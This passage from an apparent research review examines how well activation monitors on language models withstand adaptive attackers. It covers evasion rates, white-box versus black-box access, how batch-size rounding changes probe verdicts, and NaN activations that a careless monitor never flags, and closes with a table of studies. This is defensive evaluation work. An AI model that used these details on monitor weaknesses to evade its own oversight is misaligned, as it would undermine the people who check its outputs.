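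But the 37.5% evasion rate doesn't measure the attacker's effort. If each candidate takes a minute to produce and test, six successes take nearly 17 hours. A monitor that forced the attacker to try a million candidates would offer more protection, even if 37.5% of the survivors still evaded it. The rate also doesn't measure how often the model refuses. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and its monitor misses every harmful response, the evasion rate among harmful responses is 100%, but only 1% of harmful requests succeed end to end.

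Sixteen cases are also too few for a precise estimate. The researchers found no evidence that practising on four keys helped attackers, since the 37.5% evasion rate is close to the 37% measured for attackers who practised on one. However, the interval is also consistent with a rate of 60%, which would be a large improvement for the attacker. Narrowing the margin of error to about ten points either way would take roughly 90 prompts that pass the filter, or about 5,600 candidates at the same pass rate.

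### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a monitor has a weakness, but a failed one may only show that the attacker searched badly. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can't prove that a defence is robust. It can only fail to break the defence, which is weak evidence unless the researchers tried hard. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting how well the attacks worked, so that readers don't mistake a weak attack for a strong detector.

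Mistakes in evaluation code can make a detector look stronger than it is. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of one image-based detector because two versions of an attack had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, when their success rates normally differ by a few percentage points. The attack code turned out to omit a standard step, and the detector caught nothing when they ran a correct and better-designed attack. More recently, Mitra published a notice about errors in the evaluation code for a response probe.

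Putting more effort into an attack can help to show whether the defence is strong or the search was poor. Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on another of the thirteen defences for twice as many steps and from ten starting points, and the classifier's accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. They concluded that a much better attack was unlikely, partly because the defence was simple and had no obvious way to confuse the search. A monitor's designers can argue similarly by showing that the attack's success levels off as effort increases, and that the same attack code works against a weaker monitor.

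Several runs are better than one, because attacks involve chance. On one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's models, the first two runs gave a clear result about whether safeguards tend to fail together, but the result was no longer clear after the third.

Automated attacks may also miss attacks that people would find. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people competed, so their advantage may come partly from the number and variety of attackers. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace designing an attack for the particular defence.

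### How much access to give the attacker

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. Giving the attacker white-box access as well lets researchers find weaknesses that an outsider might need months to discover. If a monitor survives these attacks, its security doesn't depend on the weights staying secret.

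A white-box test can be much harder on a monitor than real deployment. An attack that succeeds half the time in a white-box test could succeed far less often for someone who sees only answers and refusals and may lose their account after a few alarms. The compute an attack needs also matters. The 13-fold increase needed against the detector RTV might stop an amateur but would hardly hinder a well-funded group.

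Tests with limited access measure this situation more directly, especially if skilled people run them on the full system. The results can go out of date quickly, because attackers may build better surrogates, share what they learn, or obtain the weights. Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing versions of a monitor with little effort and for checking that an update hasn't made it worse at catching ordinary misuse. A developer needs all of these tests, but only the adaptive ones are evidence that the monitor withstands attackers who adapt.

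### When the same input gives a different score

Even without an attacker, a monitor can give the same input two different scores. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down to 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model service processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition.

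*Same Probe, Different Numbers* measured the effect with 768 probes on three models. It varied the batch size and compared three number formats, one 32-bit and two 16-bit. Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed when probes read the last prompt token, compared with 2.8% when they read the twentieth token of the response.

Most of the changes in the response came from the model writing different words. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts then diverge. In the less precise 16-bit format, changing only the batch size produced different text in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. Where the texts differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with about 0.15% where they matched. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw the same problem when 6.3% of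 their responses changed on a second run with identical prompts, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

The study can't separate the effect of hardware from that of the number format, because the 32-bit runs of its two larger models used a different graphics processor. Results were similar in comparisons on the same processor.

Average performance at the thresholds changed little. Verdicts changed about equally often in each direction, and recall at a 1% false positive rate moved by at most 0.34 percentage points. But these probes detected spam and the tone of film reviews. According to the paper, safety probes will probably be more sensitive, because they are used on harder cases at low false positive rates, where more scores may lie close to the threshold. A developer should set the threshold with the same batch sizes and number format as the live service, and check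 how many individual verdicts change as well as overall accuracy, because overall accuracy understated the changes by a factor of two to nine.

Rounding also affects attack tests. If researchers try thousands of prompts and keep those that score just below the threshold, some will have passed by luck. Rerunning each successful prompt several times gives a fairer evasion rate. For deployed probes that read the response, the paper suggests generating text in a way that doesn't depend on batch size, feeding the generated text back through the model under fixed settings before scoring it, or measuring how often verdicts change. For audits, it suggests the 32-bit format, which reproduced every token and verdict across batch sizes in these tests.

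One model failed completely in one of the 16-bit formats. Some of its activations became too large to represent, and the computer stored them as "not a number". In most programming languages, checking whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns "false", so a carelessly written monitor would raise no alarm. The monitor should treat these values as a fault.

### How the main studies tested

The table lists the conditions behind the main results on activation monitors. Where a study ran several tests, its row describes the one closest to an informed attack.

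| Study | What the attacker knew or could use | False positive rate | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Full access in the strongest tests, scores alone in others | 1% | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues, tests with paid attackers | Answers and refusals from the full system | About 0.05% of real traffic flagged | Yes, by people |
| Kramár and colleagues | Feedback while developing the attack, but no prompts tailored to each probe | Not fixed; threshold minimised a weighted error | Only loosely |
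| Liu and colleagues | Layers, weights and thresholds | Not fixed | Yes |
| *Revisiting JBShield*, replacement detector | Full access | Threshold based on harmless and harmful prompts | Yes |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | The design of each safeguard and of the whole system | 1% for each adjustable safeguard, on separate instructions | Yes |
| *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* | Everything except the key, with no feedback from the real monitor | 1%, set separately for each key | Yes |
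| Soopal and colleagues | The rules of a text-based detector, but not the probes | At most 10% allowed for the probes | Not for the probes |
| Guan and colleagues | Nothing about the monitor | 1% intended, higher on the test data | No |
| Mitra | That a probe was in use | Reported as 0%, no longer supported | Yes, but the results are unsupported |

Only one row has a false positive rate close to what a large service needs, and in that row the attackers could not inspect the monitor's internals.
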